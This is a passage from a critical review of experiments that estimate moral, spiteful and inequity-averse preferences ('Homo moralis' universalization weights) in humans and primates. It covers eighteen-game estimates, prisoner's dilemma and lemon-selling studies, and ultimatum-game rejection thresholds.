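All the estimates so far assume that people care only about average payoffs when the outcome is uncertain. But 83% of the participants chose cautiously in a separate task with lotteries, and caution can look like fairness. In the ultimatum game with the 85–15 split, participants thought on average that 72% of responders would accept. The unequal proposal is then worth 64 points on average, compared with a certain 50 from the equal one. A selfish person who doesn't mind risk therefore proposes the unequal split, while one whose utility is the logarithm of money values it at only about 47 certain points and proposes the equal split. An economist who ignored risk would conclude that the cautious person dislikes being ahead.

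Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore repeat the analysis with logarithmic utility for everyone.

| Model, logarithmic utility | Share | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 100% | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Two types | 59% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| | 41% | 0.24 | −0.29 | 0.17 |
| Three types | 29% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| | 30% | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
| | 41% | 0.24 | −0.29 | 0.17 |

Under logarithmic utility, the representative agent's κ doubles, and the dislike of being ahead disappears. In the two-type model, the 41% group now enjoys being ahead. Of the 43 participants in the group that was indifferent to being ahead, 41 belong to this spiteful group. Both analyses use the same choices and differ only in their assumption about risk.

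Logarithmic utility fits better than risk neutrality, lowering the two-type score by 178 points without adding a parameter. That is a larger improvement than κ and reciprocity achieve together under risk neutrality. Adding κ also helps prediction more than it did before when there are two types, raising the share of correct predictions from 52.1% to 56.5%, but it makes no difference with three. The reciprocity estimates look more sensible too, since unkind treatment now makes the larger group resent being behind more.

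Logarithmic utility is only a rough description of how people value money. Van Leeuwen and Alger note that expected utility theory may poorly explain caution over small sums, which could instead reflect a particular dislike of losses. They also assume that people value their partner's money with the same curve as their own. They did not design the experiment to distinguish these possibilities.

The main analysis changed between versions of the paper. In a 2019 draft written with Weibull, Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated risk aversion for each type and concluded that 37% of participants combined spite with morality. In 2021 Van Leeuwen and Alger assumed logarithmic utility and found 38%. The final version moves spite to a robustness check and makes risk neutrality the main case, which it describes as the version registered before the experiment. The registered plan names the three kinds of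 games, the three parameters and the logit model, but it does not mention risk attitudes or the exclusion of participants. Registration therefore gives no strong reason to prefer the risk-neutral estimates, and the estimates that allow for risk aversion fit the data better.

The estimates also depend on what participants are assumed to believe. When Van Leeuwen and Alger replaced participants' guesses about others with what others actually did, one type's κ rose to 0.49, and that type also looked strongly spiteful, even under risk neutrality. Letting the amount of noise differ between the three kinds of games hardly changes the two-type results. Every type has a positive κ in all these checks, but the size of κ varies.

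### Comparing the estimates with the theorem

Van Leeuwen and Alger consider their results consistent with the theorem of Alger and colleagues, because essentially every type combines self-interest, morality and some concern for the other's payoff. But they do not test the theorem's stricter implication, derived earlier, that α should equal −β. Their published estimates support that implication less well.

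Under risk neutrality, the estimates contradict the theorem, under which α and β should sum to zero. The sum is 0.40 for the representative agent and 0.47 for the larger group in the two-type model. The smaller group doesn't fit either. Its α is 0.18, so its β should be −0.18, but the estimate is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.04.

Under logarithmic utility, the 41% group comes close to fitting the theorem. Its α of 0.24 and β of −0.29 differ in size by 0.05, which is small relative to their standard errors of 0.04 and 0.07. The formula κ = r gives a relatedness of 0.17, and the two social weights imply a fitness interdependence λ of about 0.24. Both values are within the range calculated earlier for villages of two adults. In the three-type model, the 30% group also fits, because its α and β are both statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its members are therefore Homo moralis, the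 case in which λ is zero. The remaining 29% dislike inequality in both directions, which the theorem rules out.

One problem with counting this as success is that weak selection leaves no role for risk, so people who treat money as material payoff should hardly mind risk in a laboratory. The theorem fits part of the data only if the material payoff is taken to be the logarithm of a few euros. People may think about money this way in experiments, but the theory does not imply that they do.

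The other problem is that the types vary. In the theorem, r and λ are properties of the population, so everyone should have the same weights. The estimates of κ are similar across types, as a common r would imply, but the estimates of α and β differ, and a common λ can't explain why some people enjoy being ahead while others dislike it.

### What a positive κ says about evolution

The risk-neutral κ of 0.10 is close to the average relatedness (r) of about 0.08 that researchers report for hunter-gatherer groups. Since κ doubles when the assumption about risk changes, the match deserves little weight. Anyone predicting κ from r would also have to specify whether to use the r of distant ancestors or of the participants' own communities.

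The experimenters matched participants at random with anonymous partners. If people adjusted their morality to each interaction, as the 2013 model allows, they should have been almost selfish in this setting. A positive κ therefore fits the evolutionary account only if people bring a moral habit into the laboratory, or if they and their fellow participants had learned similar values from the same sources. Both are plausible, but the experiment offers no evidence for either.

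The experiment can't show where a habit of universalizing comes from. The evolutionary theory also covers imitation, so finding that people learn to universalize from parents or teachers would not refute it. But people might universalize because they find the reasoning convincing, or because a school or church teaches it, whether or not doing so has ever helped anyone prosper. Magical thinking may also account for some of the measured κ.

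The role uncertainty in the design may strengthen the Kantian motive. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*, propose that awareness of a possible role reversal triggers Kantian concerns. If so, κ could be lower in the many situations where people know from the start whether they are buyer or seller, employer or employee.

The sample is also narrow. All the participants came to one university laboratory in a rich Western country, and Van Leeuwen and Alger recommend repeating the experiment with a representative sample. Comparing societies with different histories of migration and war would test the evolutionary explanation more directly, because the predicted weights depend on both.

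## Other tests: one-shot cooperation, selling a lemon, and monkeys

Van Leeuwen and Alger could estimate several motives together because each person played eighteen games. When people play only one game, researchers can do little more than test each motive separately, and which motive best explains people's choices depends on how the researchers measure fit.

### Six motives and one prisoner's dilemma

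Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, compared six motives using the choices of 96 students in Zürich. The students had played the sequential prisoners' dilemma in 2003, ten years before Alger and Weibull published Homo moralis. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 5. Ten points were worth 3 Swiss francs. Each student chose a first move and a reply to each possible first move, and guessed how others would reply. A die then decided which role counted.

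As first movers, 56% of the students cooperated. As second movers, 47% planned to defect whatever the first mover did, 38% to copy the first mover, 9% to always cooperate and 6% to do the opposite.

"Conditional welfare", one of the six motives, is altruism that can be stronger towards someone who is worse off. In the reciprocity model, this altruism can weaken or turn into spite after the other player defects.

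| Motive | Students who fit, eight groups | Score, four groups | BIC, one group | BIC, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 28% | 0.16 | 393 | 316 |
| Altruism | 44% | 0.02 | 398 | 323 |
| Inequity aversion | 60% | 0.28 | 361 | 263 |
| Conditional welfare | 82% | 0.26 | 371 | 208 |
| Reciprocity | 83% | 0.26 | 377 | 218 |
| Homo moralis | 83% | 0.33 | 398 | 289 |

For the first column of results, Miettinen and colleagues grouped students who had made the same three choices, gave each group the best-fitting weights, and counted the students whose choices were then optimal given their own guesses. A very flexible model does well on this count, so for the score the researchers formed only four groups, based on the replies, and subtracted the share of possible guesses that would also have fit the model. The last two columns come from a logit model and use the Bayesian information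 criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters. Lower values are better.

Homo moralis has the best score, but it comes fourth on the BIC with four groups. When all students have the same weights, it ties for last and the estimated κ is zero. Miettinen and colleagues explain that about 85% of the students answered defection with defection, which a positive weight on morality makes less likely.

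The high hit rate of Homo moralis depends on extreme differences between people. If the first mover has cooperated, the second mover earns 20 points less by cooperating than by defecting. Two people who both cooperate first and return cooperation earn 60 points between them, compared with 55 if the second mover defects. Homo moralis therefore returns cooperation only if 5κ is at least 20(1 − κ), which requires a κ of at least 0.8. The 33 students who cooperated first and copied the other player's move as second movers would all need a κ this high, while a κ of zero best fits the students who always defected. Someone with a κ between 0.125 and 0.8 should either cooperate first and never return cooperation, or defect first and cooperate only after a defection. Only 18 students chose one of these plans.

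A combination of motives needs less extreme weights. Returning cooperation also keeps the second mover from ending up 45 points ahead. In Van Leeuwen and Alger's utility function, a person who expects the partner to cooperate as first mover will return cooperation if β is at least (4 − 5κ)/9. This threshold is 0.44 without morality and 0.39 with a κ of 0.10. The larger of the two types in the eighteen games has a β of 0.35, slightly below the second threshold.

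Miettinen and colleagues did not estimate weights for each student because each made so few choices that many of the models would have fitted almost everyone. A combined model would have made this problem worse. Even the four groups are somewhat circular, since the replies that define them are among the choices the models have to explain. The results also depend on the limits set for each motive. For example, inequity aversion fits 79% of the students instead of 60% if β may exceed α.

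Students' guesses about what others would do matter as much as their motives. Students who copied the first mover expected 67% of others to return cooperation, and those who always defected expected 35%, while the true figure was 47%. Even a selfish person would cooperate first if they held the copiers' average guesses, so the copiers' first moves are not evidence of morality. Miettinen and colleagues found that the guesses were best described by weights of 0.53 on the true rate, 0.27 on the student's own reply (a sign of false consensus), and 0.19 on optimism.

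### Doing what the experimenter calls right

People may have a moral motive unrelated to universalization. Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the Right Thing*, gave online participants in the United States a choice between two ways of dividing money among three people. The equal option gave each person 13 cents. The unequal option gave the decision-maker 15 cents and the other two people 13 and 23 cents. Some participants read that choosing the unequal option was "to be nice", and others read the same about the equal option.

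The label had a large effect. In the first study, with 498 participants, 47% chose the equal division when it was labeled nice and 6% when the unequal one was. The participants also played a prisoner's dilemma. When the equal division was labeled nice, 49% of those who chose it cooperated in the dilemma, compared with 23% of the others. The pattern reversed when the unequal division was labeled nice, with 36% of those who chose it cooperating, compared with 15% of those who chose equality. This last group had only about 14 people, and the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

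Capraro and Rand found the same reversal when they replaced the prisoner's dilemma with dictator games. In a study with 379 participants, those who chose the equal division gave away 40% of their money if the label had favoured equality and 17% if it hadn't. The reversal also appeared when the labels were "more fair" and "more generous", and when being generous in the dictator game meant leaving money alone instead of handing it over. Telling participants that four out of five earlier players had chosen a particular option made little difference to the reversal. In a separate study, 369 people said which option they thought was morally right, and most chose the one the label favoured.

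A fixed concern for equality or for the total payoff can't explain these reversals, because the payoffs never changed. Capraro and Rand conclude that people have a general preference for doing what they think is right. They argue that Alger and Weibull's model can't explain their results because it covers symmetric interactions and makes no clear prediction here.

If we assume that each participant could have had any of the three roles, the model predicts that Homo moralis will choose the unequal option at any κ, whatever the label. That option pays the decision-maker more and nobody less, and if everyone chose it, people would average 17 cents instead of 13. But half of the participants chose equality when it was called nice, so they must have had another motive, such as a wish to follow a norm or to please the experimenter. The design can't separate these two motives, because Capraro and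 Rand deliberately used the labels to suggest what was appropriate. Also, only a few cents were at stake.

Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, criticized the original design because the option with the higher total payoff also paid the decision-maker more. The label's effect still seems robust. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, report that both papers found it, and that morally loaded words also change behaviour in prisoner's dilemmas and dictator games.

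Changing the available options can change people's choices, even without moral words. Capraro and colleagues describe an experiment by List in which dictators with $10 could give up to $5 to someone who had $5. About 70% gave something, most often $2.50. When List also let dictators take a dollar, the most common choice was to give nothing, although only 20% took the dollar. A fixed utility function over payoffs can't explain why adding an option that most people reject makes them less generous, even if the function includes a universalized payoff.

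Capraro and Rand found that 81% of the people they asked considered cooperation the right choice in the prisoner's dilemma. When universalizing leads to the same action that most people consider right, a general wish to do right could increase the κ estimated from neutrally worded games.

### Selling a lemon

Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested universalization more directly by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing how easily people could imagine being in the other role. They recruited 453 participants in Toulouse in 2021 and 2022. An active player could gain G by making a passive player lose L, and was better off than the passive player either way. Half the decisions used neutral wording. In the other half, the active player was a seller who could sell a buyer a "lemon", a good with a hidden defect.

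Taking the gain increases the active player's lead by G + L. A person who thinks only about the role they have therefore makes the selfish choice if

G ≥ β(G + L).

Someone who chooses before learning their role also gives the weight κ to the L they would lose if the roles were reversed. Both roles are equally likely, so the probabilities cancel out, and the selfish choice requires

G − κL ≥ β(G + L).

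The two conditions differ only by κL, so the difference between them grows with the loss L. With both roles in mind, a person with β = 0.05 and κ = 0.25 no longer takes 10 when the other would lose 90, but still takes 15 when the other would lose only 10.

Every participant always had an equal chance of being active or passive, but Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe mentioned this in only some decisions. Each participant made the same 20 choices twice, with either the wording or the reminder of the equal chance changing between rounds. The table gives the share of selfish choices.

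| Wording | Told only that they are active | Told that either role is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44% | 33% |
| Market | 58% | 41% |

The reminder made people less selfish under both wordings, as the theory predicts, but the figures combine stronger and weaker comparisons. When the same people faced both conditions, the reminder always came in the second round so that it wouldn't influence the choices made without it. Selfish choices fell by 15 percentage points with neutral wording and 19 with market wording, but some of this could come from practice or fatigue. Comparing different people's first rounds avoids this problem. The drop is then 18 points with market wording and 7 points with neutral wording, and the neutral result is only weakly significant.

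Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimated β and κ using the people who made choices both without and with the reminder. The main estimates leave out about a tenth of them, who never changed a choice between rounds.

| Wording | Share | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, one type | 100% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Neutral, two types | 55% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| | 45% | −0.07 | 0.34 |
| Market, one type | 100% | 0.10 | 0.23 |
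| Market, two types | 56% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| | 44% | −0.14 | 0.33 |

Both types have a positive κ under either wording, though the estimate of 0.34 is significant only at the 10% level. The negative values of β are not significantly different from zero. Here one group mainly dislikes being ahead and the other mainly universalizes, whereas in the eighteen games the types had almost the same κ and differed in their social concerns.

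The estimates assume that people who heard nothing about the other role didn't think about it. If some did, their moral restraint would count towards β, and the estimate of κ would be too low. The order of the rounds could make the estimate too high, especially with neutral wording, where the comparison between different people shows only half the effect.

The reminder may also have made people care more about the passive player, which would increase β. In 16 of the 20 choices, L makes up at least 74% of G + L, so raising β by about 0.2 would have nearly the same effect as a κ of 0.25. The experiment gives good evidence that imagining the other role makes people less selfish, but weaker evidence that universalizing is the reason.

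It can't separate fairness from altruism either. The active player is always ahead, so α doesn't affect the choice, and a positive β fits both motives.

### What it means that wording changes the weights

Someone with fixed weights should make the same choice whatever the options are called. Yet when the experimenters didn't mention the other role, market wording increased selfish choices by 14 points. When they did mention it, the increase was 3 points in a comparison of different people, which isn't statistically significant, and 7 points when the same people saw both wordings.

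Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe reply that evolution may have given people different preferences for different kinds of interaction that our ancestors could tell apart. People could then recognise which preferences to apply from words like "buyer" and "seller". The 2013 model allows this for morality, because κ follows the assortativity σ, which should be low among strangers in a market. But κ hardly differs between the wordings, at 0.26 and 0.23, while β falls by half. In the theory of Alger and colleagues, this would mean that relatedness stays the same but a neighbour's success becomes less helpful. The estimates imply a fitness interdependence λ of about −0.35 with neutral wording and −0.15 with market wording. People plausibly see markets as more competitive, but nobody predicted these numbers.

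The effect of the reminder is harder to reconcile with the theory. The two roles were equally likely whether or not anyone mentioned it, so a person who always universalized would have made the same choices in both conditions. Selection acts on behaviour, so if people universalize mainly when prompted, the case for an evolved κ depends on how often such prompts occur in everyday life. People who regularly swap roles, such as neighbours who take turns helping each other, might hardly need one. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe suggest field experiments to test whether mentioning role uncertainty changes behaviour outside the laboratory.

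### Monkeys

Researchers can estimate κ from choices alone, so they can study subjects who can't explain their reasons. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) applies Van Leeuwen and Alger's method to GPT-4o. In *Kantian Morality in Non-Human Primates*, Mbau, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to monkeys and apes, whose choices are more relevant to evolution. If other primates universalize, the motive can't depend on language.

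Mbau and colleagues' best data come from an earlier experiment by Vale and colleagues, in which five pairs of squirrel monkeys played a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a hawk-dove game. One pair has no data for the prisoner's dilemma. Mbau and colleagues use the 1,028 rounds in which both monkeys chose at the same time. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gives each monkey 1 more unit in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 more in the other games. A universalizer should therefore be more drawn to cooperation in those other games, which lets Mbau and colleagues estimate κ.

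The average κ is 0.59, but individual estimates range from 0 to 1. Five of the ten monkeys chose so erratically that Mbau and colleagues consider the estimates for them unreliable. The other five average 0.55. For three monkeys, individual tests reject a κ of zero, with p-values of 0.001, 0.015 and 0.022. The p-value for all the monkeys together is 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Mbau and colleagues also compare models of the monkeys' behaviour. By the BIC, a model with no social or moral motive does best, at 2,858, followed by one with only κ, at 2,861. The model with κ does best under another common criterion, which penalizes extra parameters less. Neither model explains much of the behaviour. Across all 2,056 choices, the model with κ gives the monkeys' actual choices a geometric mean probability of 50.05%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

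The direct comparison of the games is also inconclusive. The monkeys cooperated about 3 percentage points more often when cooperation had the larger universalized gain, with a standard error of 2 points. Mbau and colleagues note that the monkeys may have learned from rewards or avoided risky options. Each monkey also met the same partner repeatedly, so a selfish monkey could have had reasons to cooperate that a model of single encounters leaves out.

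Mbau and colleagues point out that the average is consistent with a κ of 0.5, which they treat as Alger and Weibull's prediction. But the 2013 theorem predicts 0.5 only if σ is 0.5, as it is between full siblings, and Mbau and colleagues have no measure of σ for these monkeys. The estimates are also so uncertain that many other values of κ would fit.

The ape data can't identify κ. Nine chimpanzees and bonobos played an ultimatum game in which the proposer could split six units 5–1, 3–3 or 1–5, and five chimpanzees played a version with two competing proposers. The average estimates of κ are 0.94 and 0.90, but Mbau and colleagues show that any κ from 0 to 1 fits these data about equally well. In the first game, they define the universalized payoff as the proposer's own share, which is highest for the 5–1 split, so universalization leads to the same split as self-interest, not the equal split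 they associate with it. If they had counted both roles, every split would average 3 units, and universalization would favour none of them.

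## Why people reject low offers: the combination applied to bargaining

In ultimatum game experiments, most proposers offer 40% to 50% of the money and responders reject offers below 20%, a robust pattern described by Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020) in *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game*. Universalization alone can't explain the rejections, since two people who refuse each other's offers both get nothing. A dislike of getting less than the other person can explain them, but it gives proposers no reason to be generous. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe work out how a person with both motives behaves.

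### An offer and a rejection threshold

In the model, each player chooses an offer to make as proposer and a rejection threshold, the lowest offer they will accept as responder, before learning which role they will have. Players have the utility function that Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated, except that β is zero, so nobody minds or enjoys being ahead.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe use "spite" more broadly than usual, to mean any positive α. Inequity-averse people also have a positive α, so the paper's conclusion that spite drives rejections doesn't rule out that the people who reject care about fairness.

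Players act on their own beliefs about others, which may be wrong. If everyone had the same weights and correct beliefs, nobody would make an offer that the other player refuses, so rejections occur in the model only when expectations are mistaken or differ. Even without rejections, the weights would narrow the range of possible agreements. In one example with a pie of 10, universalizers can settle on any offer from 2 to 8, but if they also dislike being behind, the range narrows to 3 to 7.

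The model also assumes that players expect others to offer and demand at most half. A responder is then never ahead and a proposer never behind, so α matters only to responders. If money has constant value, accepting an offer of y from a pie of w adds

(1 − κ)·y − α·(w − 2y)

to a responder's utility, while refusing adds nothing. If α is zero or negative, this is positive for every positive offer below half, and the responder accepts them all. If α is positive, some offers are so small that the gap between the players outweighs the gain. A positive α is therefore both necessary and sufficient for rejecting some positive offers, at any κ below 1. Only a complete universalizer is an exception, because someone with κ = 1 and α = 0 offers half and has no preference among thresholds up to half.

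Universalization gives no direct reason to refuse anything. As long as a player's threshold is no higher than their own offer, two people with the same plan would reach an agreement, and a slightly higher threshold wouldn't change that. But κ reduces the weight on the player's actual payoff to 1 − κ and leaves α as it was, so being behind matters relatively more. The responder refuses anything below

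αw/(1 − κ + 2α).

With α = 0.5, the smallest offer a responder will accept is 25% of the pie when κ is zero and 32% when κ is 0.46. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe describe morality as an amplifier because it raises this minimum.

### From selfish players to mixed ones

The paper's main example has a pie of 10 and money whose value diminishes very slightly. Players believe that most others would offer or accept less than a third of the pie. The table shows the plans that follow from these assumptions.

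| Player | α | κ | Offer | Rejects offers below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 3.14 | – |
| Purely moral | 0 | 0.46 | 3.16 | – |
| Purely behindness-averse | 0.5 | 0 | 3.14 | 2.39 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.46 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Very behindness-averse | 3 | 0 | 3.14 | 4.25 |
| Very behindness-averse, slightly moral | 3 | 0.03 | 3.49 | 3.49 |

The selfish player offers 3.14 only because a lower offer might be rejected. The purely behindness-averse player offers the same amount for the same reason, however large α is. The purely moral player accepts every offer and offers slightly more than 3.14. The increase is small because utility is almost linear in money here, so splitting a fixed sum more equally hardly changes a universalizer's average utility across the two roles. The increase is larger when a unit of money is worth much more to the poorer player.

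When α is small enough, a mixed player's best offer is higher than their best threshold, and they can choose each separately. With α = 0.5, this holds until κ reaches 0.46. Above that, the player would like to refuse offers they would make themselves. But two people with this plan would get nothing, so the player compromises by choosing the same number for the offer and the threshold, which is about 3.5 at κ = 0.8.

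The remaining region contains people who offer less than they would accept. In the example, people fall in this region only if they have an α above about 0.9 and almost no morality. With α = 3, a κ of 0.03 is enough to make the player raise the offer and lower the threshold until the two are equal.

Morality can make people less willing to reject low offers. The less generous group in the eighteen games proposed unequal splits, and universalization gave its members a reason to accept such splits from others. κ raises offers and thresholds smoothly only if α is moderate, a condition most people seem to meet. When Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe placed 96 of Van Leeuwen and Alger's participants in the three regions, 91 fell in the region where people choose the offer and the threshold separately. The other five would choose the same number for both. None of the 96 would refuse their own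 offer.

The combination thus explains a link between the two roles that neither motive explains alone. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite an experiment by Çelen and colleagues in which responders were more likely to reject offers lower than those they would have made. They also cite Candelo and colleagues' study of Mexican villages, where people who offered more also said they would demand more. But Çelen and colleagues attribute the link to reciprocity, and Candelo and colleagues attribute it to false consensus. Either could produce the link without universalization.

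The amplifier works only if α stays the same as κ rises, but in the evolutionary theorem of Alger and colleagues, α falls. There κ equals relatedness r, and α equals λ(1 − r)/(1 − λ), where λ measures how much a neighbour's gain lowers one's own fitness. Higher relatedness reduces α and the weight on one's own payoff in the same proportion, so the effects cancel. For players who would accept their own offers, the rejection threshold is λw/(1 + λ) when payoffs are linear in money. With λ = 0.2 and a pie of 10, people reject offers below 1.67, whatever r is. The amplifier may describe differences between individuals, but the theorem doesn't imply that more closely related groups will reject more.

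### Two kinds of rejecter

We can't tell from a refusal in the ultimatum game whether the responder wants equality or just hates getting less than the other player. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) separated the two motives by having the same people also play as dictators, who can keep all the money without risking rejection. They studied a representative sample of 754 adults from a Spanish city, who divided €20, and 623 university students.

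In the city, 45% of people rejected every offer below half, compared with 19% of the students. Most of these people also gave away half as dictators (70% in the city and 72% among the students), but some gave nothing (17% in the city and 15% among the students). In both samples, people who gave half and people who gave nothing were about equally likely to insist on half as responders, and both were more likely to do so than people who gave an amount in between.

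Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, found a similar division among 453 residents of the Tokyo suburbs. Of the 263 who rejected at least one low offer, 144 also paid to punish dictators who had been stingy to someone else. These 144 were more cooperative and generous than average in seven other games, while the other 119 were less so. The rejecters as a whole were no different from everyone else, so the contrast would be missed if they were studied as one group.

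Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe suggest that the generous rejecters have a high κ and a small positive α, while the ungenerous ones have a lower κ and a larger α. To test this, they re-estimated Van Leeuwen and Alger's three-type model for the 96 participants, with logarithmic utility, and calculated how each type would divide €10. They let β vary and assumed everyone would offer half in the ultimatum game.

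| Share | α | β | κ | Gives as dictator | Rejects offers below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 38% | 1.4% |
| 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 10% | – |
| 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0% | 3.1% |

As in the data from Spain, one type of rejecter is generous and the other gives nothing. The two types have a similar κ, so morality contributes little to this difference. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe attribute it mainly to spite, which is twice as strong in the second type. But the types differ more in β, which their theoretical model leaves out. If β were zero for both, the formula for dictator giving implies that they would give 20% and 15%, and the difference would almost disappear. A model with only α and β can describe both types, since the generous rejecters dislike inequality in both directions, while the ungenerous ones dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead.

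Setting β to zero describes the average participant reasonably well under logarithmic utility, where the estimate is −0.01. It doesn't describe either of the rejecting types, and it conflicts with the risk-neutral estimates, in which the average participant dislikes being ahead. The choice of β has little effect on the result about rejections, because responders who expect at most half are never ahead, but it greatly affects offers and dictator giving, which both rise with β.

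### Thresholds that are much too low

The types in the second table would refuse only trivial offers. Out of €10, the generous rejecters would turn down less than 14 cents and the ungenerous ones less than 31 cents. Across the 96 individuals, the average predicted rejection threshold is 3% of the pie, compared with 33% in the data of Brañas-Garza and colleagues. The average predicted dictator gives 16%, compared with 28% in a large review of dictator games and 40% in Spain. Leaving out κ and re-estimating the other weights lowers the predicted threshold to 1%, so universalization closes only a small part of the gap between the predicted and observed thresholds.

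Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe regard the exercise as qualitative. They note that a third of the 96 people have a negative α and so never reject, that role uncertainty tends to make people kinder, and that Van Leeuwen and Alger's participants rarely refused unequal splits. The shape of the utility function must also contribute, because with logarithmic utility the first few cents add so much utility that even a tiny offer is hard to refuse. If utility is linear in money, Van Leeuwen and Alger's risk-neutral estimates imply thresholds of about 11% for the larger of their two groups and 14% for the smaller, which is closer to the data but still low.

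Moderate weights would not explain the people who insist on half. If utility is linear in money, refusing €8 out of €20 requires an α above 2(1 − κ), which is 2 without morality and 1.5 with a κ of 0.25. The average estimates of α in the eighteen games were between 0.1 and 0.2. The model also predicts that ungenerous rejecters are more numerous and more demanding than generous ones, but in Spain the generous ones outnumbered them by at least four to one.

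### Reciprocity

Responders may refuse an offer because of what it reveals about the proposer. *Fairness overrides reputation* describes experiments by Falk and colleagues and by Sutter in which the proposer had only two options. Responders rejected a split of $8 for the proposer and $2 for themselves much more often when the alternative was $5 each than when it was $10 for the proposer and nothing for them. Someone who cares only about payoffs should treat the $2 the same way in both cases. Reciprocity easily explains the difference, because offering $2 is mean when the proposer could have offered $5 but relatively kind when the only alternative was to offer nothing.

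Universalization could produce part of the same pattern, although Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe don't discuss it. Take a responder with α = 0.3 and κ = 0.25 who values money linearly. Accepting the $2 adds 1.5 to her utility and subtracts 1.8 for being $6 behind. If she would have proposed $5 each, she refuses, because two people with her plan would still agree on an even split. But if the alternative is $10 for the proposer and nothing for the responder, she might well propose the 8–2 split herself. Refusing it would then mean that two people like her got nothing, which lowers her utility by a further 2.5, so she accepts.

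Experimenters could separate universalization from reciprocity by asking responders what they would have proposed. For those who would have chosen the 8–2 split in both situations, universalization gives the same strong reason to accept it each time, but reciprocity still predicts more refusals when the proposer passed up an equal split. Experimenters could make a similar comparison by having a computer choose the split. Aina and colleagues cite an experiment by Blount in which people rejected fewer offers from a random device than from a person, as reciprocity predicts.

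### Anger

Aina and colleagues test the idea that people reject offers out of frustration, which they measure as the gap between what a responder expected to earn and what the offer would bring. In their experiment, the proposer chose between a roughly equal default and a greedy offer. Some responders decided after seeing a greedy offer and could be unpleasantly surprised by it, unlike the others, who had to say in advance how they would respond to one.

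Responders rejected more often when they faced an actual greedy offer. Within that group, those who had expected the default were more inclined to reject. Neither α nor κ can explain the first result, because the payoffs were the same in both conditions. But the theory of frustration failed another test. Aina and colleagues raised the responder's payoff from the default, which should have made a greedy offer more frustrating, yet rejections didn't rise significantly.

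Other experiments that Aina and colleagues review also suggest that emotion plays a role. Responders accept more low offers after a delay or when they can tell the proposer how they feel. A short wait wouldn't change a fixed dislike of getting less than the proposer. But anger can't be the whole explanation. The participants in Spain decided in advance about every possible offer, which should have left little room for anger, and many still insisted on half.

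### Norms about what is right

People may also reject low offers because they think it is the right thing to do. Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, asked 176 people in the United States for the morally right minimum to accept, and 72% said half. To test whether this belief affects behaviour, he had 575 other people play the ultimatum game and the three-person division game that he and Rand had used, in which a label marks either the equal or the unequal option as the nice one. People who chose the equal option demanded more in the ultimatum game than people who chose the unequal one, whichever option had the favourable label. The average demands were 41% and 35% of the pie when the label favoured the equal option, and 38% and 34% when it favoured the unequal one. Capraro concludes that a dislike of inequality leads people to reject low offers and that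 a general wish to do right plays very little part. His design can't distinguish a dislike of inequality from spite.

Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) found more mixed evidence in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*. Among 819 online ultimatum game players, those who scored higher on a moral values questionnaire demanded more, as Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's amplifier predicts. But the connection came from the questions about loyalty, authority and purity, not from those about care and fairness. In a second study, half of the players read the instruction to "decide according to what you think is morally right". Responders in the ultimatum game demanded an average of 4.0 pence out of 10 with or without it.

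The same instruction did matter in the impunity game, where a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing but the proposer keeps their share. It raised the average demand from 3.4 to 4.2 pence. Even without the instruction, 37% of people demanded half. This is hard to explain with α, because refusing leaves the responder further behind. Universalization doesn't explain it either, since a person who refuses their own offer would only lose money. Some people must refuse for another reason, such as not wanting to take part in an unfair deal, though with 10 pence at stake, refusing cost them little.

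Responders can also reject offers out of concern for a third party. In *The role of morals in three-player ultimatum games*, Casal, Fallucchi and Quercia let proposers enlarge the pie by taking money from a humanitarian organization. Responders who knew about this were more willing to reject offers when the proposer had done more harm, and more willing still when rejecting would compensate the organization. Comparing only the responder's and proposer's payoffs leaves out the harm to the organization.

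None of these experiments directly tests whether universalization amplifies a dislike of being behind, because wanting to follow a norm is different from universalizing a plan. A better test would be to use the reminder from Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe's lemon experiment and tell responders that they could equally have been proposers. If universalization has this effect, the reminder should make responders with a moderate α demand more, as long as they would accept their own offers. It should make no difference to those who don't mind being behind, because they accept every positive offer anyway.
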